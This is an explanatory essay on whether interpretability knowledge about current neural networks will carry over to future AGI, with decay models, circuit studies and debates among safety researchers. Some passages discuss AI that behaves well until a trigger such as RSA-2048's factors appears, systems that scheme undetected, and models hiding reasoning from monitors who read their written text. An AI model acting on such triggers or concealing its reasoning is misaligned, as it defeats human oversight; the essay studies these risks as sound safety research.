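# Does understanding of AI systems decay as they become less like those we have?

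## What is the question, and why does it arise?

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained AI system. Researchers have learned almost everything they know about this from existing systems, first the image classifiers of the 2010s and then large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Many of them hope to use that knowledge to look inside a future artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system able to do any intellectual task that people can do) and tell whether it is dangerous. Whether today's knowledge will help with that depends on how much of it still applies as AI systems change.

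### How a network comes about, and why its makers cannot read it

People write the instructions in ordinary software, but nobody writes the details of the very long calculation that a neural network performs. Each of the network's units, called neurons, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the fixed plan of the network's parts and how they connect, but they do not choose the weights, which usually start out random. A training program then gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all those changes, and moves on to the next example. For a language model, the wanted output during most of training is the next word of a text.

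No one needs to know what a given weight is for at any step. This is why Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* (2025) describes such systems as "grown" and not coded by hand. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI language model that is small by present standards, has 307,200 neurons, and the connections in a modern model run into the trillions. Anyone who has the file can print out every weight, but they lack mechanistic understanding, which is an account of the internal parts and how they combine that lets one predict what the system will do on new inputs.

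People who look for such accounts mostly share a few working assumptions, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) spells out. They assume that the network represents features, which are concepts and properties of its input. They also assume that successive layers combine features through circuits, each a group of connected parts that carries out one computation, and that the circuits together form algorithms a person could at least partly follow.

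A small circuit from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, makes this concrete. A researcher who writes as jylin04 describes it in *Transparency and AGI safety*. One neuron responds strongly to black-and-white pictures. To see how it manages this, researchers look at its connections to the layer before, and find large negative weights on neurons that respond to bright colours. Simplified, the neuron computes

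output = max(0, b − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ − …)

where b is a fixed starting value, each c is the response of one colour neuron, and each w is the size of a negative weight. In a grey photograph every c is near zero and the output stays near b. A strong enough patch of red makes one of the terms large, and the output drops to zero. So the network has learned something like "black and white means not this colour, nor that one, nor that one". The account is mechanistic because it makes predictions: delete the colour neurons and the detector should start to fire on colourful pictures. It is also less secure than it looks. Many small weights lead into the neuron from elsewhere and might matter together, the network might detect black and white a second time in some other place, and it was people who chose the label "black-and-white detector", after looking at a limited number of images.

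InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which runs the same small detectors over every part of an image. Most large language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to move information between positions in a text. Researchers have found structure in transformers too. Time reports that when Anthropic's model Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", scientists at the company could see it choose "rabbit" before it began the line. But *Transparency and AGI safety* points out that one theory may not cover both architectures, or even one architecture at two different sizes. The universality hypothesis is the idea that similar features and circuits appear across models and tasks, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, still treats it as unproven.

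Interpretability researchers have already had some trouble with this. They first hoped to find one neuron per concept, did not, and then had some success treating features as combinations of neurons. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models in 2024 and 2025.

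One neuron in InceptionV1 responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Many of them, including Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire, concluded that neural networks in general pack unrelated concepts together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence, and that the late layers were hard to interpret largely because the architecture overloaded them and the tools were weak. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, he finds 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Others doubt how far his argument holds. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment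 Research Center put the share of top models' workings that anyone understands below 0.01%. If Cammarata is right, though, the field spent years working around a problem with one architecture that it had mistaken for a general property of neural networks.

### A filter for dangerous systems

In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020), Daniel Filan, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), plainly stated the ambition behind much of this work. He wanted to understand other people's systems well enough to identify the dangerous ones and prevent their release. Most alignment proposals instead include a design for a safe system.

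Filan's argument starts from a guess that powerful AGI will consist of parts roughly like neural networks, with a great many adjustable numbers. Training will not guarantee how such a system behaves afterwards, because training uses situations that people can simulate, and the world is hard to simulate, especially once the system is acting in it. Filan's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody knew in 2020, so no training run that year could include them. A system could in principle behave well until it saw the factors and then behave differently, and no amount of testing would have revealed this. Filan also assumes that if developers could easily check whether a system would be disastrous, they would do so and hold back any that failed. The goal of research is then to make this check easy, and possible before anyone deploys the system.

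Such a check needs a mechanistic account of the system, reached by methods simple enough to trust. It also needs a theory of what counts as a belief, a preference or an agent, defined by facts we can find by inspecting the system before it runs. Defining an agent as whatever is best predicted by assuming that it pursues a goal would not work, because we would have to watch the system act first, and by then it could be doing harm.

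One criticism Filan raises against himself is that all this relies on AI continuing to look much like the machine learning of the day. He replies that a good general theory of how to make systems transparent would reduce this dependence, and that such a theory plausibly has to start with people tinkering with the systems they have. Both replies are reasonable, but they are in tension with his earlier argument against a rival plan, which is to begin with simple systems, scale them up slowly and fix problems as they appear. He rejects that plan because the problems might grow abruptly, so that a system slightly smarter than people could be far more troublesome than one slightly less smart. If behaviour can change that abruptly, the internals might too, and tinkering with earlier systems would then prepare people poorly for later ones. Rohin Shah, who answered Filan point by point, pressed him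 mostly on the resources required, and on whether they grow faster than the systems do.

### Assuming something about a system that does not exist

Filan's admission is an instance of a general difficulty that jylin04 describes in *Thoughts on AGI safety from the top*. If we assume nothing about a future AI system, it is a box that takes in facts about the world and gives out actions that change the world, and the problem is to choose the box's contents so that people like the result. This problem is too broad to make progress on, because anyone who could solve it would already know how to steer the world toward better states and would hardly need the AI. Researchers therefore have to assume some structure inside the box. Each added assumption narrows the range of systems under study, which makes them easier to say something about but also raises the risk that the AGI people actually build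 falls outside that range.

The value of a line of research is roughly the chance that its assumptions hold times the progress they allow. To use invented figures, a project that assumes only that AGI will learn from data might have a 95% chance of being relevant. A second project that assumes a transformer trained to predict text might allow ten times the progress. If the second project has a 30% chance of being relevant, it is worth about three times as much as the first. If the chance is 5%, it is worth about half as much.

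The product treats relevance as all or nothing, which is too crude. A finding about transformers might partly hold for their successors. How much holds presumably depends on dissimilarity, which is how far the new system differs in size, architecture, training method, subject matter or ability from those researchers have studied. Transfer decay is the decline in how much carries over as dissimilarity grows. If the decay is gentle, research that is somewhat wrong about future systems is still useful, and narrow projects look good. If it is steep, such research is hardly more useful than research that is very wrong about them.

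One kind of assumption, which jylin04 calls cognitive, concerns how a future system will think or act, whatever its parts are. Early work on AI safety often assumed that a system's motivation is separable from its intelligence, so that a generally intelligent system could be given any goal. Under that assumption, it made sense to work on writing down what humans value and leave building the intelligence to others. A change of architecture does not affect this assumption, because it does not depend on any particular architecture. But it is hard to say why real systems should fit it, and in the concrete examples people know of, motivation and intelligence do not separate so neatly.

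A microscopic assumption is that the mechanical details of a system studied today are close enough to those of future systems for the lessons to remain relevant. Work on making present-day language models behave well depends on such an assumption, as does studying the black-and-white detector to learn about AGI. Researchers can run experiments on these systems because they already exist, which is a large advantage. But the more specific the work, the more researchers have to assume. jylin04 compares a general technique for analysing neural networks, which might work on anything resembling a neural network, with a study of how best to word requests to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which may apply only to models that produce text in the same way.

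### The nearsightedness penalty

The worry that early work misses its target predates this debate and arose outside interpretability. The philosopher Toby Ord raised it in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay about when to work on threats to humanity's survival. He wrote that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to address it. He imagines someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI was not the greatest danger, that this part of AI was not the critical part, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. The same effort would then have achieved more if she had waited. Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done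 later.

That figure is an admitted guess, and it covers much more than transfer. Most ways to waste the decade have nothing to do with whether findings about one AI system hold for another. Ord also measures distance in years, which only roughly tracks dissimilarity, since a field can keep one architecture for a decade or drop it in a year.

Ord also gave reasons to start early. Correcting the direction of a whole field, training, and bringing in more people all have benefits that last longer if done early. He thought an hour spent early on bringing in people could well yield a hundred later. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that its stages must be done in order, so adding people later cannot get them all done at once. Ord was least sure about this last reason, but it matters a good deal for interpretability. If understanding AGI takes a long series of discoveries, waiting for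 AGI before starting is a bad plan, even if the early discoveries are imperfect.

In *Transparency and AGI safety*, jylin04 adopts the idea as a "nearsightedness penalty" on present-day safety research, which grows the longer AGI takes to arrive. As a historical comparison, the post notes that Arthur Eddington anticipated the discovery of nuclear processes in stars around 1920. Someone who worried then that people would one day harness such energies, with catastrophic results, would have been right within about twenty-five years, but could have done very little for nuclear safety before quantum mechanics was developed. In a footnote, jylin04 concedes that this person could have learned the physics of their time and been ready.

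The size of the penalty now depends on how long AGI will take, and opinion on that has changed. jylin04's post, written in about 2021, gave a range of ten to five hundred years. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2038 for AI able to transform the world, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred, and grants that it is already debatable whether the best systems count as AGI. Ord expects the main technologies to be much the same as today's if such AI comes in 2028, but expects major changes if it comes in 2035. He notes that nine years before he wrote, there were no transformers or large language models. He therefore advises less enthusiasm for work tailored to the details of the present, and lists foundational research among the things worth a long wait.

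### What a researcher should do about it

Someone who believes that findings about present models will also apply to very different systems should study present models in as much detail as possible, because each circuit they work out contributes to understanding AGI. Someone who believes that the findings will apply only to similar systems should prefer research that applies most widely, such as a theory of how training produces features, or should train students or leave the detailed work to people who can study the later systems directly.

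*Thoughts on AGI safety from the top* doubts that the algorithms of its time will scale up to AGI, but gives reasons to study them anyway. If AGI is scaled-up machine learning, the work applies directly. If AGI is more like a person, continually discovering new goals, researchers can still use present systems to build tools and intuition that they later apply to AGI. The post cites one success, the reuse on transformers of strategies developed for image classifiers, and adds that there seems to be no other way to make progress on interpreting future systems. But the only available approach can still be insufficient, as it was for someone worrying about future technology in 1920, who had only the physics of the time to study.

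The best response also depends on what goes wrong. If old findings stop holding but each new system is no harder to study than the last, researchers can start afresh every time, but they need to work fast. Cammarata's work gives some hope that they can. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that he could interpret 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023, and that with modern AI tools he now finds a single main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500, though the two measures may not be quite the same. If new systems are instead harder to understand even when studied directly, speed alone may not be enough, and researchers would do better to work on training methods that produce more readable networks, which Filan also wanted. If the only obstacle is that future systems do not exist yet, the sensible course is to learn what there is to learn and be ready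 to move when they arrive, as the worrier of 1920 could.

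## What would strong decay mean in exact terms?

Doubts about applying today's research to AGI rest on three claims, each of which can be true when the other two are false: old findings may stop holding (transfer decay), new systems may be harder to understand even for people who study them directly (intrinsic difficulty), and nobody can study a system that does not exist yet. Strong decay is the claim that the effort needed to understand a system multiplies with each further step of dissimilarity from today's systems. It could come from transfer decay, intrinsic difficulty or both.

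### Three claims that come apart

Tiny networks that do clock arithmetic show how findings can fail on a system that is no harder to study. On a clock face, 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. Researchers train networks to do the same with 59 numbers, then work out how they do it. An early study concluded that a small transformer places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, as the hand of a clock does. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) held the attention constant and reported that the changed network used a different algorithm. It averaged the positions of the two numbers, which gives a point inside the circle, and read the answer from the slice where that point fell. The earlier explanation did not fit the changed network, but the researchers could still work out what it did. When they isolated one circle at a time, the "pizza" formula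 accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's outputs and the "clock" formula for 75%.

Later work undermined part of this. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined whole groups of neurons in the same trained networks and found the same disc-shaped pattern in both. They concluded that both run the same algorithm and that the clock version does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a shared algorithm beneath the low-level differences. The apparent failure to transfer was therefore largely a misdescription of the first network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' experiments do, however, include a clearer example of a finding that does not transfer. A network that receives the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, forms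 a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc, though the same analysis describes it just as well. The broader finding that all these networks form one of two related surfaces does transfer, so whether a finding transfers depends partly on how generally it is stated.

Large language models show the reverse case, in which findings hold on systems that are harder to study. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention) that attend to the previous word. He used Pythia, a family of open research models, in sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Such heads appeared in every size at about the same point in training, after roughly two billion words and word fragments. A full account of a large model is still hard to produce. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal*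 (2026), examining heads one by one, as researchers did in small models, becomes infeasible in large ones because heads in different layers can combine in so many more ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that most methods find the circuit behind a single output word, while complex behaviour unfolds over many.

The absence of a system can also be the only obstacle. Trott had nine versions of each Pythia model that differed only in their random starting weights. Within a size, the growth of these heads over training was almost identical from one version to the next, with an average correlation of 0.99, though the heads often ended up in different layers. Someone who had studied eight versions could have said a good deal about the ninth before anyone trained it, and would have found it no harder than the rest, but could not have looked inside it. For the opposite case, a commenter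 on Filan's *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* imagined handing a laptop to nineteenth-century scientists. They would have the whole machine in front of them and little knowledge that applied to it. (The commenter thought the analogy overstated the difficulty of neural networks.)

Decay is separate from the ordinary diminishing returns on studying one system. A first rough account of a network usually takes little effort, and completing it takes much more. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of transformers in which most weights are zero, reports that its circuits can be made arbitrarily accurate by including more connections. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that much of a model's complexity handles exceptions that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in those cases. The effort increases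 here even though the system stays the same. Measuring decay therefore requires fixing the level of understanding and varying the system, since a rough account of one network can't be compared with a thorough account of another.

### Five kinds of dissimilarity and no common scale

A new system can differ from familiar ones in size, architecture, training method, subject matter or ability relative to people, and not all of these differences make it harder to understand. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) traced three types of circuit in six language models. In models where groups of attention heads share some of their weights, the circuits sat in one or two heads and broke cleanly when the researchers disabled those heads. In models of comparable size where every head has its own weights, the circuits were spread out and varied with the input. Difficulty did not rise steadily with size, and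 engineers had adopted the easier-to-read design to make models cheaper to run. A less familiar system can even be much easier to understand. The circuits in the weight-sparse transformers were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary transformers of similar quality.

*Thoughts on AGI safety from the top* places training methods on two scales, one for how much a system plans before it acts and one for whether its goal is fixed in advance or learned. An image classifier does no planning and has a fixed goal, a Go-playing program plans toward a fixed goal, and people plan and keep discovering new goals. Research on classifiers might apply well to systems that differ from them on one scale and poorly to systems that differ on the other.

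Subject matter affects how well researchers can understand a network, because they have to recognise what it is responding to. A commenter on *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* pointed out that everybody is used to looking at images, which helps with image classifiers but not with networks that handle DNA or drug structures. The reply was that specialists know what such data mean and can work upward from there. The commenter also said that AI systems overtake people much sooner in these fields than in recognising pictures, which seems harder to answer. Subject matter and ability therefore tend to change together, and their effects are hard to separate.

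Combining all five into one distance requires deciding how large an increase in size equals a change of architecture. Treating them as equal when they reduce transfer by the same amount would be circular, because the distance is supposed to predict that reduction. Trott describes a model by its architecture, starting weights and training data, and says that clear principles for sorting models into types are still lacking.

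A more modest approach compares the patterns of numbers inside two networks as they process the same inputs. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, ran six tests of 24 such measures, using 14 architectures. One test checked whether a measure could distinguish networks that had learned correct labels from networks that had memorised random ones. No measure was best throughout. CKA, a popular measure, ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that work on graphs. Networks can be similarly accurate but differ in what they rely on, so there is no general fact about similarity for a measure to get right. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) still calls the performance of these measures "very task-dependent". They also require access to both networks, so they can't be used on an AGI that nobody has built.

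### Findings, methods and skills

Understanding that carries over can be a finding, a method or a researcher's skill. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats whether methods transfer and whether conclusions transfer as separate open questions, and notes that the vast majority of work has covered just three model families, one for images and two for text.

A method can work on a new kind of model even when findings about earlier models don't apply to it. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, and researchers developed its use in interpretability largely on models of ordinary text. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) applies it to models of antibodies, where no finding about English grammar could hold. Methods can also fail to transfer, and *Understanding AI from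 the Inside* warns that an intervention that steers one model may not work on another.

Skill is knowing what to try first and which neat results to distrust. *Thoughts on AGI safety from the top* cites a case in which Chris Olah's team reused strategies from image classifiers on transformers. The team again recorded which natural and artificial inputs made each neuron respond, and found neurons for vowels and for short phrases. No image classifier had such neurons, so the findings were new, but the method was old and the team was practised in it. Findings could therefore decay steeply while methods decay slowly and skill hardly at all.

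### A simple model

The following model is an illustration and not a law that anyone has measured. It pretends that a single number d gives the dissimilarity between a new system and the nearest one that people already understand. E₀ is the effort of reaching some fixed level of understanding when d is zero. Under weak decay, every step of dissimilarity adds the same amount of work:

effort = E₀(1 + ad)

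Under strong decay, every step multiplies the work by the same factor:

effort = E₀ · exp(kd)

The constants a and k determine how fast the effort grows with each step. Suppose E₀ is one year of a team's work, a and k are both 1, and the new system is six steps away. Weak decay gives 1 + 6 = 7 years. Strong decay gives e⁶, or about 403 years, because each step multiplies the effort by about 2.7. A field could plan for seven years of work but not for 403, and if each discovery depends on the one before, much of that work could not be done in parallel.

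### One jump or many steps

The figure of 403 years assumes that people go straight from the old systems to the new one. In the discussion under *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, one participant objected that laptops "did not fall out of the sky one day". Engineers developed them over years, understanding each part along the way, and people might do the same with neural networks. The reply was that this works if developers build small modules, understand them and assemble them into larger ones, but that doing so would make them much less competitive. Training a whole network at once and then trying to understand it is more like studying a laptop that did fall out of the sky. The reply also suggested a compromise: train a moderately capable system, work out what its modules do, and use those modules in a more capable one.

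The model shows how much is at stake. Suppose that people study intermediate systems in turn, spaced evenly, so that n steps of size d/n cover the whole distance. The total effort is then n · E₀ · exp(kd/n) under strong decay and E₀(n + ad) under weak decay. With the same constants as before:

| Equal steps | Years under strong decay | Years under weak decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 7 |
| 2 | 40 | 8 |
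| 3 | 22 | 9 |
| 6 | 16 | 12 |
| 12 | 20 | 18 |

Under weak decay, every intermediate system adds a year of work and saves none, so the best plan is to wait and jump. Under strong decay, a single stop halfway cuts the work by nine tenths. Smaller steps reduce it further until the fixed work each new system adds outweighs the saving. Setting the derivative of the total with respect to n to zero gives n = kd, which is six steps here, each multiplying the effort by e. The total is then e · kd · E₀, which grows only in proportion to d. At twice the distance, one jump would take about 163,000 years, while twelve steps would take about 33.

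Gradual domain adaptation, a problem in machine learning, is a close formal relative of this one. A classifier trained on labelled examples of one kind has to adapt to another kind, for which it has only unlabelled examples. It can adapt in one go, or work through intermediate examples, labelling each batch itself and retraining on its own labels. An earlier analysis gave an upper bound on the final error that grew exponentially with the number of steps, which suggested that adding steps does harm. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a much smaller upper bound. One part of it grows in proportion to the number of steps, because labelling mistakes accumulate, and another part shrinks, because the classifier sees more examples. The best number of steps balances these two effects, and the steps should be evenly spaced along the shortest path between the two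 kinds of data.

Adapting in steps can bring large gains. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on handwritten digits rotated further and further. Methods that adapt in one jump get 44 to 52% of the final digits right. Most stepwise methods get 84 to 97%, though one gets 63%. The gap is smaller on portrait photographs from different decades, where one-jump methods get 72 to 74% right and stepwise methods get 83 to 88%. These results make the stepwise argument plausible, but they can't be used to estimate k for interpretability, because they measure a classifier's errors and not the work people must do to understand one.

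### What the saving depends on

The intermediate systems have to exist, and a later section covers whether AI development moves in small steps. In the model, if one of the five intermediate systems is missing, people must cover two units of distance at once, and the total rises only from 16 years to 18. If three in a row are missing, it rises to 60 years, nearly all of it spent on the one large jump. Huang and colleagues say their own method has a similar limit and may fail when intermediate cases are missing, out of order or interrupted by an abrupt change.

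People also have to understand each system before developers build the next. Every step in the example takes a team 2.7 years, so if a new system arrives each year and several teams cannot split the work, understanding falls further behind with every release. A wrong account of one system also becomes the starting point for studying the next, much as wrong labels do in gradual adaptation.

Finally, the distances have to add up, so that six steps of one unit cover six units. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) notes that a chain of intermediate cases has a longer total distance if it strays from the best path. AI companies do not choose their next model to suit interpretability research, so a sequence of commercial models might stray far from that path.

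### Why starting from scratch caps the curve

Transfer decay alone cannot force anyone to spend 403 years, because a team can ignore old findings that don't help and study the new system from scratch. If that takes S years, the effort rises exponentially with distance until it reaches S, then stays flat. If S is 50, the curve flattens at a distance of about 3.9, and the six-step route is still worth taking because it takes only 16 years. If S is 10, starting from scratch takes less work than the six steps.

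But the team has to notice that the old findings don't help. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* describes negative transfer, in which knowledge from a distant source worsens results on the new task. Researchers who trust an outdated account of how networks store concepts could likewise spend years working from it and exceed S.

Methods and skills that carry over make S smaller, and so does automation. Trott considers the objection that once automated tools can find the circuits in any new model, nobody will need findings to transfer. S would then be so low that d would hardly matter. He replies that people would still want a theory of what makes two models alike, if only to make sense of all the results. That is a good reason to want such a theory, but a low S would still answer the worry about decay.

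Effort can therefore keep multiplying over long distances only if S itself grows with d, meaning that the systems become intrinsically harder to understand. Small steps help much less with this difficulty, because they narrow the gap between what people know and what they study next but don't make the last system simpler. Suppose that half of the exponent in the example comes from the gap and half from the difficulty of the system itself. One jump still takes 403 years. Six steps now take about 80 years instead of 16, including 33 for the last system alone, and the total is again exponential in d.

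### Telling strong decay from weak

Strong and weak decay look alike over short distances. Suppose a team needs one year to understand a familiar network and 2.7 years for one that is a single step away. Both strong decay with k = 1 and weak decay with a = 1.7 fit these figures. At two steps, the predicted time is 7.4 years under strong decay and 4.4 years under weak decay. At three steps, it is 20 years and 6.2 years. Telling the curves apart therefore takes at least three systems at increasing distances, and more if the measurements of effort are rough. On a logarithmic scale, strong decay is a straight line and weak decay is a curve that flattens.

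The comparison also needs the same tools throughout. Tools improve so fast that the same network could take a team far less time a few years later. If researchers study the less familiar systems later, with better tools, strong decay could look like weak decay or none.

To find the cause, two equally skilled teams could study the same new network, one with all the earlier findings and one without them. The uninformed team's time measures S, and the other team's lead measures how much the findings helped. If the lead shrinks on less familiar networks while the uninformed team's time stays level, the findings are becoming less useful but the networks are no harder in themselves. If the uninformed team's time rises too, the networks are also harder in themselves. A third team could study an intermediate network first and count the time spent on both. If strong transfer decay is the whole problem,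 and S is high enough not to matter, this detour should save time overall once kd exceeds about 1.4, whereas under weak decay it never should.

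## Why think that understanding decays sharply?

Few researchers have measured how much more effort it takes to understand AI systems that are less like those we have, so the case for a steep rise rests mainly on arguments. Most of the people who made them were asking whether AGI would be dangerous. Several of their arguments suggest a simpler pattern than strong decay, in which findings carry over well up to some point and very few do beyond it.

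In the model from the last section, suppose that effort follows weak decay for the first five steps, and that beyond them people have to start from scratch, which takes 50 years. A system four steps away then takes 5 years to understand, and systems six and twelve steps away each take 50. Under strong decay, those two took 403 years and about 163,000 years. Small steps save an enormous amount of work under strong decay, but they don't help anyone cross a break with no systems in between. Once a team has put in the 50 years, though, it can work from the new system, and similar systems are quick to understand again.

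### Human-like planners and language models

Thane Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) makes the bluntest case for sharp decay. It starts from the fact that people steer the world toward their goals, and do it better the more intelligent they are. People can also plot and deceive, and they fight viciously over small differences in values. A system with these traits and more intelligence than any person could defeat us, so the dangerous kind of AGI is by definition in the same class as people.

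Ruthenis takes his next premise from his opponents, who study real models and find no hidden schemer inside them that works out how its actions would change the world. They infer that AGI would be safe, but he concludes that language models are not on the way to AGI and that an AGI need not share their limitations. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the two classes overlap, because that person is in effect claiming that the field has already found the general recipe for intelligence.

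Nobody, he writes, would study the hand-written bots in a shooting game from around 2000, or a 2010s network that reads handwritten digits, and then claim to know which algorithms a large language model runs. Nor would studying gorilla neurology help anyone win a debate about moral philosophy against a human. These comparisons aren't equally good. People wrote the game bots line by line, so they don't share a training process with language models. The digit reader does, and Chris Olah's team had some success reusing strategies from image classifiers on transformers. We could also learn quite a lot about how human neurons work from gorilla brains, even though they would be useless for the debate. How much understanding carries over depends on the question, and the low-level parts two systems share are probably a poor basis for judging whether one of them is plotting.

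Ruthenis worries most that people won't notice when their understanding stops applying. In his scenario, an optimist builds a sound theory of how present models work and correctly concludes that they can't scheme. The optimist then resumes making models more capable, runs into a limitation of the architecture, and finds a small change that removes it. The change also removes a property on which the safety conclusion depended, but the optimist still thinks of the system as a slightly modified language model, and still believes that language models are safe. The new system schemes, and nobody has aimed interpretability tools where they would detect it. Such an accident is more likely than it sounds because, in Ruthenis's view, the property that keeps the models safe also limits their ability, and AI developers constantly work to remove such limits.

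The discussion under the essay contains a possible example of a finding that would not carry over to a new architecture. A transformer runs through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces, and this run, called a forward pass, has room for only so much step-by-step reasoning. Longer reasoning has to go through the text that the model writes, and anyone who monitors a model by reading that text depends on this limit. One commenter suspected that Mamba, an architecture that carries a hidden state from word to word, has no such limit, and sketched a test. Researchers would give both kinds of network a chain of easy calculations, plant an error in the written working, and train the networks to reach the right answer anyway, so that they had to do the real calculation outside the text. Someone else in the discussion had written that a single pass is weak in Mamba too, for theoretical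 reasons very similar to those for transformers. So people who knew both architectures had different expectations about whether the limit would hold in Mamba.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that the first AI to matter may not be far more capable than people. He argued that perfectly aligned systems as able as a person, but cheap and a hundred times faster, could vastly exceed all existing alignment work within a year. On his view, the AI that people need to understand is less different from current systems than Ruthenis assumes. He also thought it about 15% likely that AI would automate research while still unable to do serious planning within a forward pass. Its planning would then be in readable language, and most accounts of how an AI could secretly turn on people would not apply. Another commenter thought the chance much higher, since architectures that are efficient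 to train in parallel tend to be weak in a single pass. A third objected that training would probably reward models for hiding their thoughts, and that developers were already working on architectures that don't need the written text.

Greenblatt also called "nearly no data" an overstatement. He agreed that well-behaved chatbots are poor evidence about much stronger systems, but he thought researchers could learn a lot from careful experiments in which they deliberately build models with a dangerous flaw and study it. Ruthenis conceded that his title may have been "clickbait" and that present training does provide some data about how rewards and the training procedure shape a system. He still held that the algorithms inside present models may lack something central to an AGI's thinking, so nobody should infer an AGI's limits from theirs.

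The remaining claim is narrower than the title, and plausible. It implies that understanding drops once, at the boundary of the class of human-like planners, with no steady multiplication of effort on either side. It does not imply that an AGI is intrinsically harder to study, since one might be as easy to study as a language model once someone looks. The claim's weak point is the boundary. Time reported that Claude chose the rhyme "rabbit" before it began a line of verse. That is far from planning a coup, but it is a small case of working backward from a result, in a model that Ruthenis's argument puts outside the planning class. If planning comes in degrees, understanding might decline gradually instead of dropping at one point.

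### The prediction about discoveries

Ruthenis made a prediction in 2023 that people can now check. He wrote that language models, however large they grew, would not make "stellar scientific discoveries where they autonomously invent whole new fields or revolutionize technology".

In autumn 2026, mathematicians got proofs from AI that most of them had not expected to see for decades, if ever. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers. OpenAI released a proof that the quantum theory behind the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. On November 24 it released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimization. These are stellar discoveries by any ordinary standard, but they are not clearly what the rest of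 his sentence describes, because settling a famous question is different from founding a field. People had posed the problems long before, and Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, note that the nuclear-force proof rests on earlier human work that OpenAI failed to credit properly. Still, someone who took the 2023 essay as a guide would have expected far less, and I think the prediction was mostly wrong about what AI would do.

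His defence would be that the models changed. He had tied the limit to "the current training setup", which in 2023 meant learning to predict text and then some adjustment to human preferences. Since then, developers have added large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a problem and training strengthens the ones that reach a correct answer. Rewarding results over many steps of reasoning is much closer to teaching a system to plan than teaching it to predict text. He partly allowed for this in 2023, when he conceded that language models with extra machinery or slight tweaks might not be "mere" language models. But he expected that route to need too much computing power, and thought a new architecture would reach AGI first. So far, extended reasoning has taken language models much further than he expected.

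Anyone who makes this defence also commits to further claims. If reinforcement learning moved these models into the dangerous class, researchers can already study members of that class. Findings about models trained only to predict text should also often fail on the same models after reinforcement learning, which researchers can test. And since Ruthenis holds that the limits on ability and on danger are the same, models that have passed the limit on ability should be able to scheme.

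### The worrier of 1920

Someone could reject any boundary between classes and still think present work is too early because the theory it needs is missing. jylin04 gives the example of a person in 1920 who feared nuclear energy but could do little about it before quantum mechanics was developed. The argument assumes that people need a theory of a danger before they can prevent it, that nuclear physics had no such theory in 1920, and that the study of AI is now at a similar stage.

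The history only partly fits. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, dates the physicist's idea of a nuclear chain reaction to September 1933. Enrico Fermi later put the chance that it would work at 10%. According to the Nuclear Museum, physicists such as Hans Bethe had by then begun to apply quantum mechanics, first used to understand electrons, to the inside of the nucleus. But nuclear fission, the reaction that made the bomb possible, was discovered by experiment and surprised nearly everyone. Fermi was certain that he had made elements heavier than uranium. Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann set out to repeat his work, and in 1938 Hahn and Strassmann got a result so startling that Meitner's nephew, Otto Frisch, was at first inclined to doubt it, as Inference recounts.

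Safety work then went quickly. Four years later, Fermi's team started the first reactor, a pile of 45,000 graphite blocks with uranium inside, under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. If Anyone Builds It's *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* points out that the location alone would break modern safety rules. But Fermi had thought of control rods before he built the pile, and the reaction grew much as he had calculated. Once physicists had the right theory, it worked on a machine that nobody had built before, so the worrier would have lost little by waiting for 1938.

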